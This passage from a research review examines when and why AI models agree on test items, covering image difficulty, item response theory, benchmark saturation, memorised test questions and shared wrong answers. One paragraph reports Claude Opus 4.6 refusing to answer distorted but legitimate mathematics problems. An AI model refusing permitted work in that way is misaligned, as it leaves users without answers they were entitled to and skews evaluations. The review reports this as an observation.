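Kwok and colleagues also found that the difficulty of many images changed between architectures by more than chance could explain, and only a minority of images had scores that did not depend on the model. For most types of score, the results on eight images were enough to tell two architectures apart perfectly. The images whose difficulty changed most were visibly harder than those whose difficulty stayed the same. This suggests that the easy images on which networks agree will be mostly the same whichever networks the researcher chooses, while the hard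 images on which they agree will depend more on that choice.

Which images count as easy also depends partly on chance in training. Suppose a researcher trains the same network five times, averages each image's difficulty scores and splits the images into an easier and a harder half. Repeating this with five new training runs would move between 5% and 20% of the images into the other half, depending on the difficulty score used. For the same reason, which inputs two models agree on is likely to depend partly on chance when each model is trained only once.

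Language models show a similar mix of shared and model-specific difficulty. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it was for models to learn which of two chatbot responses was preferred. Pairs that were easy for smaller models were usually easy for larger ones too. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the study counted most pairs as easy. It included the easiest 63.7% for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the easiest 81.3% for one with 14 billion. Even if the two models' difficulty rankings were unrelated, about 81% of the smaller model's easy pairs would count as easy for the larger one.

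Two other results from Gao and colleagues are more convincing. Across 40 training runs of four models, the models learned 300 test examples in a very consistent order. A 7-billion-parameter model also benefited from training on examples ordered by their difficulty for a 3-billion-parameter model, though slightly less than when they were ordered by their difficulty for the larger model itself.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared a language model of 37 million parameters with one about 20 times larger that had trained on about 19 times as much text. Their losses were strongly correlated, including on individual examples, though somewhat less so on a few tasks.

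Small models can also differ from larger ones in ways that have nothing to do with difficulty. *RELIC* (2025) asked models whether a string of symbols obeyed a grammar in the prompt. Most models found the same strings hard, even among strings of similar length. The two exceptions were GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, probably because they were biased towards saying that a string obeyed the grammar. If a researcher substituted one of them for a more accurate frontier model, the inputs on which the models agreed would include too many strings that do obey the grammar, whether or not they were easy.

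### Why unanimous answers say little about ability

*Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. Researchers now apply it to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

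P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Suppose a small model has an ability of 0 and a frontier model has an ability of 2. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73%. On a question of difficulty −4, they are 98.2% and 99.8%, so both will almost always get it right.

Statisticians measure how much a question reveals about a model's ability by P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This value is highest when P is 1/2. About 14 questions of difficulty −4 would reveal as much about the small model's ability as one question of difficulty 0.

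When every model solves a question, the best-fitting estimate of its difficulty is minus infinity. The answers show that the question is easy for these models but not how easy. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that when language models stand in for students, difficulty estimates become unreliable for easy questions that nearly all the simulated students get right. If no model solves a question, the answers alone aren't enough to tell whether the question is very hard or the answer key has a mistake.

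The Rasch model also shows what an agreement requirement discards. Let θ_F be the frontier model's ability and θ_S the small model's. For any question, the chance that only the frontier model is right, divided by the chance that only the small model is right, is

e^(θ_F − β) / e^(θ_S − β) = e^(θ_F − θ_S).

The question's difficulty cancels out. If the researcher has no other information about difficulty, all the evidence about the gap in ability comes from questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. In the previous section's worked example, the discarded questions include about 263 that only the frontier model got right and about 52 that only the small model got right. That is a ratio of 5 to 1, or an ability gap of about 1.6.

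### Unanimous items as models near the ceiling

The 13 image networks from 2021 got almost a third of ImageNet wrong. Frontier models now score nearly perfectly on many tests, which changes the balance between trivial and impossible items.

The clearest item-level figures are for models that take both images and text. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks to 12 such models from five companies, with eight attempts per item. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. There were 695 items (3.0%) that no model solved. The remaining 47% or so fell in between.

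These figures aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet, because the tests and cut-offs differ. But we would expect better models to leave only a small share of items unsolved. As models improve, they all come to solve the in-between items, and defective items make up more of what is left. Reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of the 695 unsolved items had a problem such as a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or unreliable scoring. An item that two strong models both fail may therefore be defective.

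The share of nearly solved items varied widely between benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues first removed items that models could answer without seeing the image. Of the remaining items, 74.1% were above the 90% cut-off in CountBench, a test of counting objects, compared with 1.0% in MME-SCI, a science benchmark, and none in ZeroBench, which its creators designed to be extremely hard. Requiring agreement could therefore keep most of one benchmark and little of another, changing the mix of skills in a combined test.

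Removing the nearly solved items, along with the defective ones and those that didn't need the image, made differences between models easier to see. In a comparison of 27 models, the gap between the top five and the bottom five grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points, although the ranking hardly changed. The result was similar when Meding and colleagues removed the extremes from ImageNet.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives related figures for text and code tasks. It sampled items that the three strongest models from one half-year had all solved. It then counted how many of those items every model in the comparison had solved, including weaker models and models from the following half-year. The table adds up two such comparisons, each with 15 or 16 models.

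| Area | Items that the three strongest earlier models solved | Items that every model solved | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Mathematics | 200 | 102 | 51% |
| Coding | 159 | 52 | 33% |
| Cybersecurity | 149 | 94 | 63% |

The researchers sampled evenly from four levels of difficulty, so the percentages don't apply to whole benchmarks. The results still show that an item can be easy for the best models but be excluded from the agreed set because a weaker model fails on it. This happened to two-thirds of the sampled coding items.

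The same study also found that items whose scores no longer separate models can still provide information about the models' ability. An AI judge read pairs of correct solutions and decided which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these judgements to predict how well models would do on harder items. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

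This advantage shrank as the agreement rule became stricter. The error was 19% of the baseline's when three earlier models had to solve each item, and 49% when every model had to. In science, the strictest rule produced an error of 118% of the baseline's, though that estimate is very uncertain. One reason for the decline may be that the stricter rule removes the items on which strong and weak correct solutions differ most visibly. But the rule also changed which items counted as harder, and therefore which abilities the researchers were trying to predict, so the cause is uncertain.

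### Testing whether agreed inputs are easier

Most of the evidence so far has a circularity problem. Suppose a researcher measures a question's difficulty by the share of models that get it right, *q*. If the group of models is large, two models picked at random are both right or both wrong with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

Agreement is 100% when *q* is 0 or 1, and 50% when *q* is one half. The researcher will always find the most agreement on the easiest and hardest inputs, because difficulty and agreement are both calculated from the same answers.

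A fair test of whether these inputs are easier needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models whose agreement is being studied. It could come from people or other models. The results would count against the idea if agreement stayed flat as difficulty rose, or if it rose again on the hardest questions because the models chose the same wrong answers. They would also count against it if models that played no part in the selection did no better on the inputs that were kept than on those that were discarded.

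#### Difficulty measured with other models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) come close to such a test in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They applied the Rasch model to public results from thousands of language models on six datasets and sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty. They then tested Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the difficulty estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easier to the harder groups.

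This result is about accuracy, but accuracy limits how often two models can both be right. If two models are each 95% accurate on the easiest group, they must both be right on at least 90% of it. If they are each 40% accurate on the hardest group, they can both be right on at most 40% of it. With accuracies like these, requiring the same *correct* answer must favour questions that are easy for other models. Requiring only the same answer might not, because two models can also agree by making the same mistake.

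#### Difficulty measured by people

Human measures of difficulty give weaker support. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used six such measures, including school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps, and found that models were less accurate on harder questions by every measure. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics and language models' average accuracy. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), difficulty estimated from models' answers generally rose with the human-assigned levels of a mathematics benchmark but varied more within the harder levels.

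Kordi and colleagues found weaker relationships on most datasets. Their highest correlations with model-based difficulty were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MATH, the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08.

The items that are hard for models also overlap only modestly with those that are hard for children. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave the same cognitive tasks to children and to models that process images and text. Within a task, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. Compared with the models, the children were relatively good at addition and relatively bad at fractions.

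Disagreement among people doesn't reliably show which inputs are hard for models either. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies in which language models grade short written answers, found no reliable link between how consistently human graders scored the answers to a question and how well the models graded them.

Given these results, the agreed questions may be much easier for models than the full set while looking about as hard to a person. Similar grade levels or expert ratings for the kept and discarded questions are therefore only weak evidence that the kept questions are representative of the full set.

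#### The missing test

The experiments with people by Meding and colleagues used information from outside the networks' answers, but the main experiment compared trivial images, which the networks all got right, with impossible ones, which they all got wrong. Because the networks were unanimous on both kinds, the 81% result doesn't show that unanimous images as a whole are easier than the in-between ones.

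None of these studies measured how often two language models give the same answer at each level of a difficulty scale built without those two models. Researchers could do this fairly easily with question-level results from thousands of models. They could estimate difficulty from half of the models and measure agreement among the other half, leaving out close relatives so that neither half contains near-copies of models in the other. They would need to know which answer each model gave, not just whether it was right. They would also need to account for memorised questions, because a hard question that many models saw in training would look easy on a scale built from those models' results.

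## How much agreement comes from memorised test items?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which includes test questions with their answers. If two models recall the published answer to a question, they will agree on it even if neither could have worked it out. Requiring agreement could therefore favour questions that both models saw in training. Nobody appears to have measured directly how many of the inputs that models agree on are memorised. The closest evidence comes from studies that alter test questions and compare models' accuracy on the original and altered versions. In a few cases, the published accuracies show that agreement must have fallen.

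### Why memorised questions pass more often

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A *memorised item* is one that a model answers by recalling that data instead of working out the answer. An item can be contaminated without being memorised, because a model may train on a question and retain nothing useful from it.

Contamination is common in public training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for finding exact matches in huge text collections, searched DCLM-baseline, a widely used collection of web text. It flagged 27.7% of MMLU questions as contaminated, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Two models trained on this collection could have learned the same answers from the same pages.

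Training on test questions can raise scores a lot. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

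How much recall adds to agreement depends on how well the models would do without it. In this invented example, two models answer four-option questions, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match a third of the time. Without recall, each model is 40% accurate on hard questions and 95% accurate on easy ones. The table shows how often they would agree on contaminated questions if each model recalled the answers to half of them.

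| | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | 28% | 90% |
| Each model recalls half, independently | 52% | 95% |
| Both models recall the same half | 64% | 95% |

Suppose 30% of the hard questions are contaminated and both models recall the same half of those. Contaminated questions would then make up about 50% of the hard questions on which the models agree. With the same contamination and recall among easy questions, they would make up only 31% of the easy questions on which the models agree. Memorisation should therefore distort the agreed set most on tests that are both hard and widely published.

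Recall by only one model has less effect. If the frontier model had memorised the answer to every hard question and the small model had memorised none, they would agree on 40%, compared with 28% without recall. But if two wrong answers matched 80% of the time, the frontier model's recall would lower agreement from 45% to 40%.

### Exact copies, near copies and familiar types

The clearest evidence that rival companies' models can recall test items verbatim comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs from open-source projects, and the fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The published examples are of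 different tasks, so they don't show how many tasks all three models had memorised.

Models can also use memory to pass tasks that are close to impossible without it. OpenAI found 31 such tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a specific name that the task description never clearly asked for. The model mentioned the name in its written reasoning, along with roughly which software release had introduced it. If two models pass a task like that, shared exposure in training is a more plausible explanation than shared skill.

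Near copies of test items are harder to find than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. The best standard filter for removing test items from training data caught only 6.5% of the duplicates.

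Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, so higher agreement on contaminated problems may be partly due to their being easier rather than to memorisation.

Models can also become familiar with a type of problem without seeing the test items themselves. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. It stayed flat on a separate set of detective puzzles, though Olmo 3 had done little better than chance on those before the training. When the researchers mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. Two models could therefore agree more often on a whole benchmark because both had been trained on similar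 questions, even if neither had memorised any answers.

### How researchers detect memorisation

Searching the training data for test items is the most direct method, but most companies keep that data private. Finding a copy of an item also doesn't show that the model relied on it. Most studies therefore look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers.

#### Altered questions

A model that recalls an answer should keep giving it after a small edit changes the question's meaning, and may fail when the question is only paraphrased. A model that reasons should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the paraphrase. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this test because some of its models solved mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, and they could have either calculated the answers silently or recalled them.

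GSM-Symbolic, an early example from 2024, turns school mathematics problems into templates and changes their names and numbers. A model that has memorised the method can still pass this kind of test, because the same steps work. Changing a premise so that the old method fails is a stricter test, but the new problem may also be harder.

The result can depend on whether the edit changes the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar entities in documents with fictitious ones and asked nine models questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed with the replacement, but only three did significantly worse on questions whose answers stayed the same.

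Altered questions can also cause failures that have little to do with memory. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) distorted the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 53% and 47% for two open models, while most closed frontier models lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Its accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. An open model and a frontier model that agree on the original problem may therefore disagree on the distorted version if only one can parse the text.

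#### Fresh questions

Researchers can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of such questions modelled on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A model that had only memorised the old answers should do worse on the new questions. But the new questions may differ in difficulty or quality, and familiarity with the question type would raise scores on both sets. In the MuSR experiment, for example, training on one half of the questions raised scores on the unseen half by 20 points, yet the unseen half would have looked like a clean test.

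#### Missing parts

If a model still gives the published answer after a researcher removes information needed to derive it, the model must have got the answer some other way. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tried this with three frontier models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. Some of the models' answers could not have come from the remaining examples. The models may have memorised these answers or guessed them from patterns in better-known languages.

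A related test hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied it to MMLU questions and flagged an average of 72.5% of them as memorised across six frontier models. That figure probably overstates how many answers were memorised, because a knowledgeable model can often guess the missing part. The results also conflict with those of another test in the same study. The fill-in test flagged science and mathematics most often, but rewording the questions reduced accuracy most in law and ethics.

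#### Behaviour during training

A model in training often reaches the right answer to a problem in its own way before it starts copying the solution in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, recorded the highest accuracy a model reached on each training problem before it memorised that solution. The average of these scores explained 88% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on new problems across training runs and checkpoints. On problems with low scores, models often failed when the researchers started the answer with a short phrase such as "We know that".

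This method can distinguish between two problems that a finished model answers equally well. But it requires the training solutions and copies of the model saved throughout training, which outside researchers don't have for closed frontier models.

### Do models agree less on altered questions?

#### Competition mathematics

The best recent evidence comes from *VeRA*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-5 turn each problem in a benchmark into a small program that generates new versions with different numbers, names or wording and calculates the answers. They then gave the original and new problems to 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Experts checked all the new problems except those based on GSM8K. Two of the four sources of original problems were the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition.

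| Source | Average accuracy on originals | Average accuracy on fresh versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely published) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely published) | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, published for longer) | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh versions of both AIME papers. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the original problems, because accuracy barely changed on Beyond-AIME and fell twice as far for the older AIME paper as for the newer one. Accuracy also fell further for the older paper when two other models wrote the fresh versions.

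This is a good argument, but each AIME paper has only 30 problems, so a 14-point drop amounts to about four problems going from always solved to never solved. Some of the fresh versions were also harder. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed on a version with 12 corners, which has more cases to work through.

Cheng and colleagues published each model's accuracy, which puts limits on how often the models could agree. On the original AIME 2024 problems, Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, was right 94.0% of the time and GLM-4.6, an open model, 90.7%, so both must have been right on at least 94.0 + 90.7 − 100 = 84.7% of the problems. On the fresh versions, GLM-4.6 was right only 71.7% of the time, so both were right on at most 71.7%. A rule that required both models to give the same *correct* answer would therefore have kept at least 13 percentage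 points fewer of the fresh problems than of the originals.

GLM-4.6 lost more accuracy than most models, but the same calculation for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, another open model, gives a drop of at least 8.7 points. The accuracies aren't enough to determine what would happen under a rule that also counts matching wrong answers.

#### School mathematics

GSM8K shows the opposite pattern. In a separate check, Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,319 test problems and one new version of each. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

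| | Original problems | Fresh versions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,265 (95.9%) | 1,291 (97.9%) |
| Both wrong | 28 (2.1%) | 10 (0.8%) |
| One right, one wrong | 26 (2.0%) | 18 (1.4%) |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The models were both right more often on the fresh versions, which we would not expect if memorised answers had inflated their agreement. More likely, rewriting removed faulty questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong labels and bad questions caused most of the models' errors on most of the benchmarks it checked. Faulty questions can make strong models fail together, which would also explain why κ fell even though the models did better.

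#### Problems that need a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 279 of the hardest competition problems in MATH. They wrote two altered versions of each problem. The original method could still solve the simple version, while the hard version needed a different method.

o1-mini's accuracy barely changed, from 94.3% on the original problems to 95.0% on the simple version, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%. On the hard version, both scored about 78%. Given these scores, both models must have been right on at least 86.7% of the originals but at most 78.1% of the hard versions. This drop in agreement is weak evidence of memorisation because the hard versions require harder mathematics.

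The evidence of memorisation is clearer in older models. Some of the problems came from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants, which could be solved by the same method. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants. Its advantage on the training problems therefore disappeared once the details changed. If such a model agreed with another model on the original training problems, much of that agreement could have come from memory.

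### Do models make the same mistakes on altered questions?

Two models can agree on a wrong answer to an altered question if both repeat the memorised answer to the original. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an example using the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle in which a game-show contestant should switch doors. The researchers altered the puzzle so that the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching. If a study kept every question on which two models gave the same answer, it would keep this one for any two of those models.

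Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, studied the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. They took 30 popular riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each item ten times without extended reasoning.

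All nine models did worse on the altered versions of the riddles, with their average score falling from 84.9% to 50.7%. 100 people scored 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions, so the altered versions weren't harder in general. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered versions came from treating the question as if it still had a trick.

To test for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that recalled more riddles were better at answering them. Recalling a riddle went with higher odds of solving it (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving its altered version (0.76). This links memory to both success and failure more directly than a drop in average accuracy does. A shared memory of the original trick would make two models more likely to give the same wrong answer, but these results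 don't show how often that happened.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found similar errors in 11 models on 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models often repeated a remembered solution that no longer fitted the puzzle.

Models appear to give the old answer less often in competition mathematics. On the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb*, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors matched the answer to the original problem, as did 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61 errors. So both models gave the old answer on at most 9 of the 279 problems, about 3%. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation in a broader sense, such as using a familiar method where it no longer applies, caused about 40% of o1-mini's errors. Two models that misuse the same method may still reach different answers.

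### Evidence against memorisation as the main cause

Some studies have found little effect from memorisation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link between models' exposure to language-understanding benchmarks and their performance on altered versions of the items. The paper treats this as evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but not as proof, because its indicators of exposure were noisy for most models.

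Errors in an answer key provide another test for memorisation, since a model that has memorised the key should repeat them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examined a benchmark for identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence. When reviewers corrected 211 labels, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers changed from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, so it had seldom repeated the published mistakes on those items. But the reviewers mainly checked items on which a panel of models had disagreed with the published label. Models that had memorised a wrong label would have agreed with it, making the item less likely to be reviewed.

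Work on forecasting comes closest to testing how leaked answers affect the similarity between models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models might have learned some of those outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. Removing the flagged questions left 414 and hardly changed the average correlation between the models' errors, which went from 0.771 to 0.781.

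This suggests that leaked questions did not produce the correlation, but it is weaker evidence of how often memorisation makes models agree. The rule for flagging leaks itself depends on agreement, so it also removes easy questions that all three models could forecast confidently, and it misses leaks that only one or two of them had memorised. Removing only questions on which the models agreed would also tend to lower the agreement rate among the remaining questions, whether or not any questions had leaked.

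The measure of error is also a problem. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two models' errors on a question therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If the forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, and have the same variance, the correlation between the errors is

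Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)).

Suppose 30% of the events happen, so the outcome's variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and each model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, so their variance is 0.04. The correlation is then 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, higher than either figure Spiro reports. This is only an illustration, because real forecasts contain information about the outcome, but it shows that a correlation near 0.77 could persist after removing leaked questions even if the models' forecasts had little in common.

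## How often do models agree because they share a shortcut or a mistake?

Two models can give the same answer to a question that neither has memorised or can work out if they follow the same surface clue or choose the same plausible wrong answer. The evidence on shared mistakes is much better than the evidence on shared shortcuts, because researchers can count matching wrong answers directly, but a right answer looks the same whether it came from a shortcut or from reasoning.

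### Shared shortcuts

A partial-input test hides part of an item that a model should need to answer correctly. If the model still does well, the visible part must contain clues to the answer. A well-known early example is from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right on about 67% of the items in SNLI, a widely used dataset, where guessing would have scored about 33%. The people who wrote the items had left patterns in them, such as the frequent use of words like "nobody" in contradictions.

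If two models relied entirely on the classifier's rule, they would agree on every item and be wrong on a third of them. A shared shortcut can therefore lead models to agree on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone. But partial-input tests like these show only that a shortcut exists. A model that sees the whole question may not use the shortcut, and two models may use different shortcuts. So we can't use these results to estimate how much of the agreement between two models comes from shortcuts.

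The order of the options can also affect the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mainly measures how often a single model from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family agrees with itself. One experiment shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam with four options per question. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position didn't matter.

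This shared tendency to pick D less often would add little agreement by itself. Two models that guessed at random with those preferences would match about 26% of the time instead of 25%. Position could matter more on individual questions, for instance if both models tend to pick the first plausible option.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models on 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. The models averaged 66% with the options and 51% without them. Lucky guesses could explain most of the difference, since a model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%. The other 3 points might come from clues in the options, from ruling some options out, or from the grading, since a panel of five AI judges marked the answers given without options.

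Direct evidence shows that selecting questions on which models agree can hide a model's sensitivity to the order of the answer options. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,700 exam questions, presenting each question eight times with the options in different orders. They measured how often a model that answered correctly in the first presentation answered incorrectly in a later one. They then repeated the measurement on only the 487 questions that all eight models had answered correctly in the first presentation.

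| Model | Later errors on questions it first got right | Later errors on questions all eight first got right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 35.9% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 30.4% |

A researcher who studied only the shared successes would conclude that option order hardly affects GPT-6.1-sol. Some of the difference is unrelated to order, because the selection also removes lucky guesses and other unstable answers. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash went wrong on 42.1% of its initial successes even when the order stayed the same. The selection rule is also stricter than most studies would use, since it requires eight models to give the same *correct* answer.

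### How often wrong answers match

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and HuggingFace had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models were wrong, 97.5% of model pairs on Helm and every pair on HuggingFace chose the same option more often than random choice would produce.

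Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 GPQA questions, using chance rates that account for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Models compared | Questions both got wrong | Match expected by chance | Actual match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on Helm (Kim and colleagues) | varies by pair | 33% | 60% |
| Pairs on HuggingFace (Kim and colleagues) | varies by pair | 13% | 42% |
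| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 15 | 31% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 14 | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 12 | 27% | 50% |

Ding's samples are very small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the three comparisons show an effect in the same direction as the much larger study, and they involve models from rival companies.

#### Do better models share more mistakes?

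Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to match in their wrong answers. In their statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Sharing a company adds only about 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, while sharing a company adds 7 and sharing a base architecture adds 8.

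This may mean that better models are becoming more alike, but the match rate is measured only on questions that both models get wrong, and that set changes as the models improve. Suppose a test has 20 questions with a wrong answer key, and all the models give the correct answer to them. A researcher would count 20 matching mistakes for any pair of models. If two weak models both fail another 60 questions and match by chance on a third of them, their match rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If two strong models both fail only 9 other questions and match on 3, their rate is 23 out of 29, or 79%. The strong models look more alike, although both pairs match on a third of their real mistakes. Questions with one very tempting wrong option would have a similar effect.

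Kim and colleagues' data don't show how much of the trend comes from such questions. Faulty or unfair questions do account for some shared failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models failed 5 of the 305 multiple-choice questions. One depended on a document that the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested point of doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", but models tended to choose a specific answer instead.

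This study's 87% match rate for wrong answers may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm. If two of three failing models choose B and the third chooses C, 67% of them choose the most popular wrong option, but only one of the three pairs matches. The share choosing the most popular wrong option is higher than the share of matching pairs whenever the wrong answers differ. It is also 100% on any question that only one model failed, which raises the average unless the researcher leaves such questions out.

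#### Judgements without a clear right answer

Models can also agree on an interpretation that people don't share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classified why the student was struggling. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa, which shows how often two raters choose the same label beyond chance. Unlike error consistency, a related measure, it doesn't need an answer key. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the labels that the human raters settled on together.

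The study attributes the gap to biases the models share, which is plausible because the models tended to make the same kinds of misclassification. But the human labels are not a perfect standard either, since the kappa between the two raters was only about 0.59 before they discussed their labels.

### Measuring similarity beyond chance

The match rate among wrong answers excludes every question that at least one model got right. CAPA, Goel and colleagues' correction to error consistency (described in the first section), covers all the questions.

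The calculation starts with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. If *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₂(*i*) are the probabilities that the models give to option *i*, then

observed agreement = average over questions of Σᵢ *p*₁(*i*) × *p*₂(*i*).

The next step is the agreement we would expect from independent models. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If each question has *k* options and each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong ones, then

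expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

CAPA combines the two in the same way as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

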